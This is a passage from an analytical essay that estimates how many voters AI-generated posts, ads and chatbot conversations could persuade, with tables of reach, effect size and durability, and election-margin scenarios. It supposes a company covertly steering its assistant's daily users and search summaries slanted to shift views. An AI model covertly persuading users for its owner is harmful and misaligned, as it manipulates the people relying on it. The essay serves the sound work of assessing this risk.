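share of people reached × effect per person reached × share of the effect that lasts × (1 + onward transmission).

A one-point effect here means one more person in every 100 supports the campaign's position. Some experiments instead measured how far people moved on an agreement scale, so their points are only roughly equivalent to these. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, for example, the chatbot moved answers by the equivalent of 9 points on a 100-point scale and raised support for the tuition policy by 13 points.

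| Input | Posts in feeds | Advertising | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share reached | 1% to 20% | 16% to 80% | 0.4% to 0.9% |
| Effect per person reached, in points | 0.06 to 0.84 | 0.13 to 1.82 | 5.9 to 13 |
| Share that lasts a month | 0.36 to 0.42 | 0.36 to 0.42 | 0.36 to 0.42 |
| Onward transmission | 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.6 |
| Average lasting change, in points | 0.0002 to 0.11 | 0.007 to 0.98 | 0.009 to 0.08 |
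| People changed, out of 100 million | 200 to 113,000 | 7,500 to 980,000 | 8,500 to 79,000 |

The reach of posts is the weakest input. The low value is the share of Twitter users who received most of the Internet Research Agency's posts, and the high value is a guess at what a very successful campaign might reach. Chen and colleagues report that a month of advertising on YouTube could reach 42 million people, or about 16% of American adults. The 80% figure is for a campaign that buys space on every major platform. The chatbot values are for a case in which every adult sees an advertisement for the conversation. The low value is the response rate without payment, and the high value is the rate when people were offered a gift card and 73 of the 8,253 reached sent at least two messages.

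The table starts from effects measured in surveys, where a written message moved people by about 6 points and a video or chatbot by 13. For posts and advertisements, it uses 1% to 14% of that effect, the lowest and median answers that experts gave Chen and colleagues. For chatbots, it uses 45% to 100%, because voters recruited by email moved about half as far as paid survey-takers. The shares of the effect that last come from the British chatbot experiments. The 0.6 for onward transmission comes from canvassing about turnout, and turnout probably spreads more easily than political views.

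| Moving one input from low to high | Posts in feeds | Advertising | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share reached | × 20 | × 5 | × 2.3 |
| Effect per person reached | × 14 | × 14 | × 2.2 |
| Share that lasts | × 1.2 | × 1.2 | × 1.2 |
| Onward transmission | × 1.6 | × 1.6 | × 1.6 |

The estimate depends most on reach for posts and on the effect per person for advertising. Better evidence on how long persuasion lasts would barely change it, unless the effects of some conversations hardly fade, as happened in an experiment in which a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories.

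The high figures probably overstate the effect in a contested election. An advertising effect of 1.82 points per viewer is hard to reconcile with the experiment that removed political advertisements from Facebook and Instagram and found no detectable change. An effect that large is more plausible for an unfamiliar proposal that nobody is campaigning against. The formula also assumes that the people reached are as persuadable as everyone else, but the Internet Research Agency mostly reached people who already agreed with it.

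### Ten times the posts

Suppose a feed campaign reaches 1 million of the 100 million adults once each. With the high values for the other inputs, it changes about 5,600 minds. If AI lets the operator publish ten times as many posts, and each gets as many views as before, the number of minds changed depends on who sees the extra posts.

| Who sees the extra posts | People reached | Minds changed |
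|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the original campaign) | 1 million | 5,600 |
| Only new people | 10 million | 56,000 |
| 70% the same people, 30% new people | 3.7 million | 21,000 |
| Only the same people | 1 million | 5,600 |

In the third row, exposure is as concentrated as it was for the Internet Research Agency's posts, where 1% of users received 70% of the exposures. Posting ten times as much then changes less than four times as many minds.

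The last two rows rest on the simplifying assumption that repetition adds nothing. In experiments, people who hear a claim repeatedly are somewhat more likely to believe it. But the effects of repeated messages clearly don't just add up. Simon and Altay cite a field experiment that showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months. Even the low advertising estimate implies a lasting effect of about 0.05 points per view, so 754 views would add up to more than 35 points, but the experiment found only small effects on turnout.

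### What could break the ceiling

A sharing rate (R) near 1 would make reach grow much faster than the number of posts. Raising R from 0.23, the average for ordinary tweets, to 0.9 would multiply the number of sharers nearly eightfold without any extra posts, and raising it to 0.99 would multiply that number by another ten. AI would have to make posts much more shareable to raise R that far, and the 16% advantage in reposts for AI misinformation on X is far too small. If many operators tried at once, the extra posts would also push R down.

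The formula would also fail if people's trusted contacts included fake accounts. If people trust fake contacts as much as real ones and the threshold is two contacts, ten times as many fake contacts can bring roughly 60 times as many people to the threshold. The estimate leaves out this disproportionate increase because it treats each person's response as independent of what their contacts think.

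A company that controls a popular assistant already has a large audience. Pew Research Center reports that about half of American adults use chatbots and 24% use them daily. If one company served all the daily users, the 1-point shift from eight weeks of covert persuasion would change about 240,000 people in a population of 100 million. That is three times the high estimate for a campaign that has to advertise its chatbot, although the true covert effect might be zero.

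Search engines could reach even more people. In Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026), 60% of adults said they ever read the AI summaries above search results. If slanted summaries changed the views of 0.5% of these readers, that would be 300,000 people in a population of 100 million adults. People who don't own these AI systems may also be able to influence their answers. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) reports that language models occasionally link directly to material from foreign influence operations.

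The owner of a feed's ranking system can also reach nearly every user. The 2020 experiments on Facebook suggest that this power has limits, since months of changes to people's feeds had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. But those experiments removed reshares, showed less from particular kinds of sources, or put posts in chronological order, and none promoted one message to everyone.

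### Small shifts and close votes

A shift of a tenth of a percentage point can still decide an election. If one side trails by 200,000 votes out of 100 million, it wins if just over 100,000 of the other side's voters switch, because each switch narrows the gap by two votes. The high feed estimate of 113,000 people would be enough if all of them voted and switched to the trailing side.

Few elections are that close. If the margin were equally likely to fall anywhere between a 10-point loss and a 10-point win, an effect as large as the high feed estimate would change the winner about 1% of the time, and one as large as the high advertising estimate about 10% of the time. An operator who can concentrate on one closely divided state or district has a better chance of changing the result, if the campaign can find undecided voters there.

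Researchers would struggle to confirm such an effect afterwards. An experiment would need about 4 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 percentage points between people who saw a campaign and people who didn't. A close result is not by itself evidence that a campaign decided it.

### Comparison with the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, draws a similar conclusion about the present. It lists experiments that found effects of 9 points for written messages about policy and 12 points for conversations. But it finds little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread in the real world or works better there than human-made content. It gives some of the same reasons, including that distribution often costs more than generation. If 0.9% of adults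 had a conversation that moved them by 12 points, the average immediate change across the population would be only 0.11 points.

The assessment probably understates how much misleading content on social media is AI-generated. It puts the share at around 1% of flagged content, whereas Drolsbach and Pröllochs found 7% among posts with helpful Community Notes on X. The higher figure would not change the estimate much, because it measures the share of misleading posts made with AI, not how many people those posts persuade.

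The assessment leaves open whether the risk will rise sharply, as training improves and people depend more on AI, or level off because of real-world obstacles. Training that doubled the effect of each conversation would double the chatbot estimate. Greater dependence on AI could raise it much more. If the 24% of adults who use chatbots daily all had one open political conversation as persuasive as those in Chen and colleagues' survey, the average shift in support would be about 3 points at first and about 1.2 points after five weeks.
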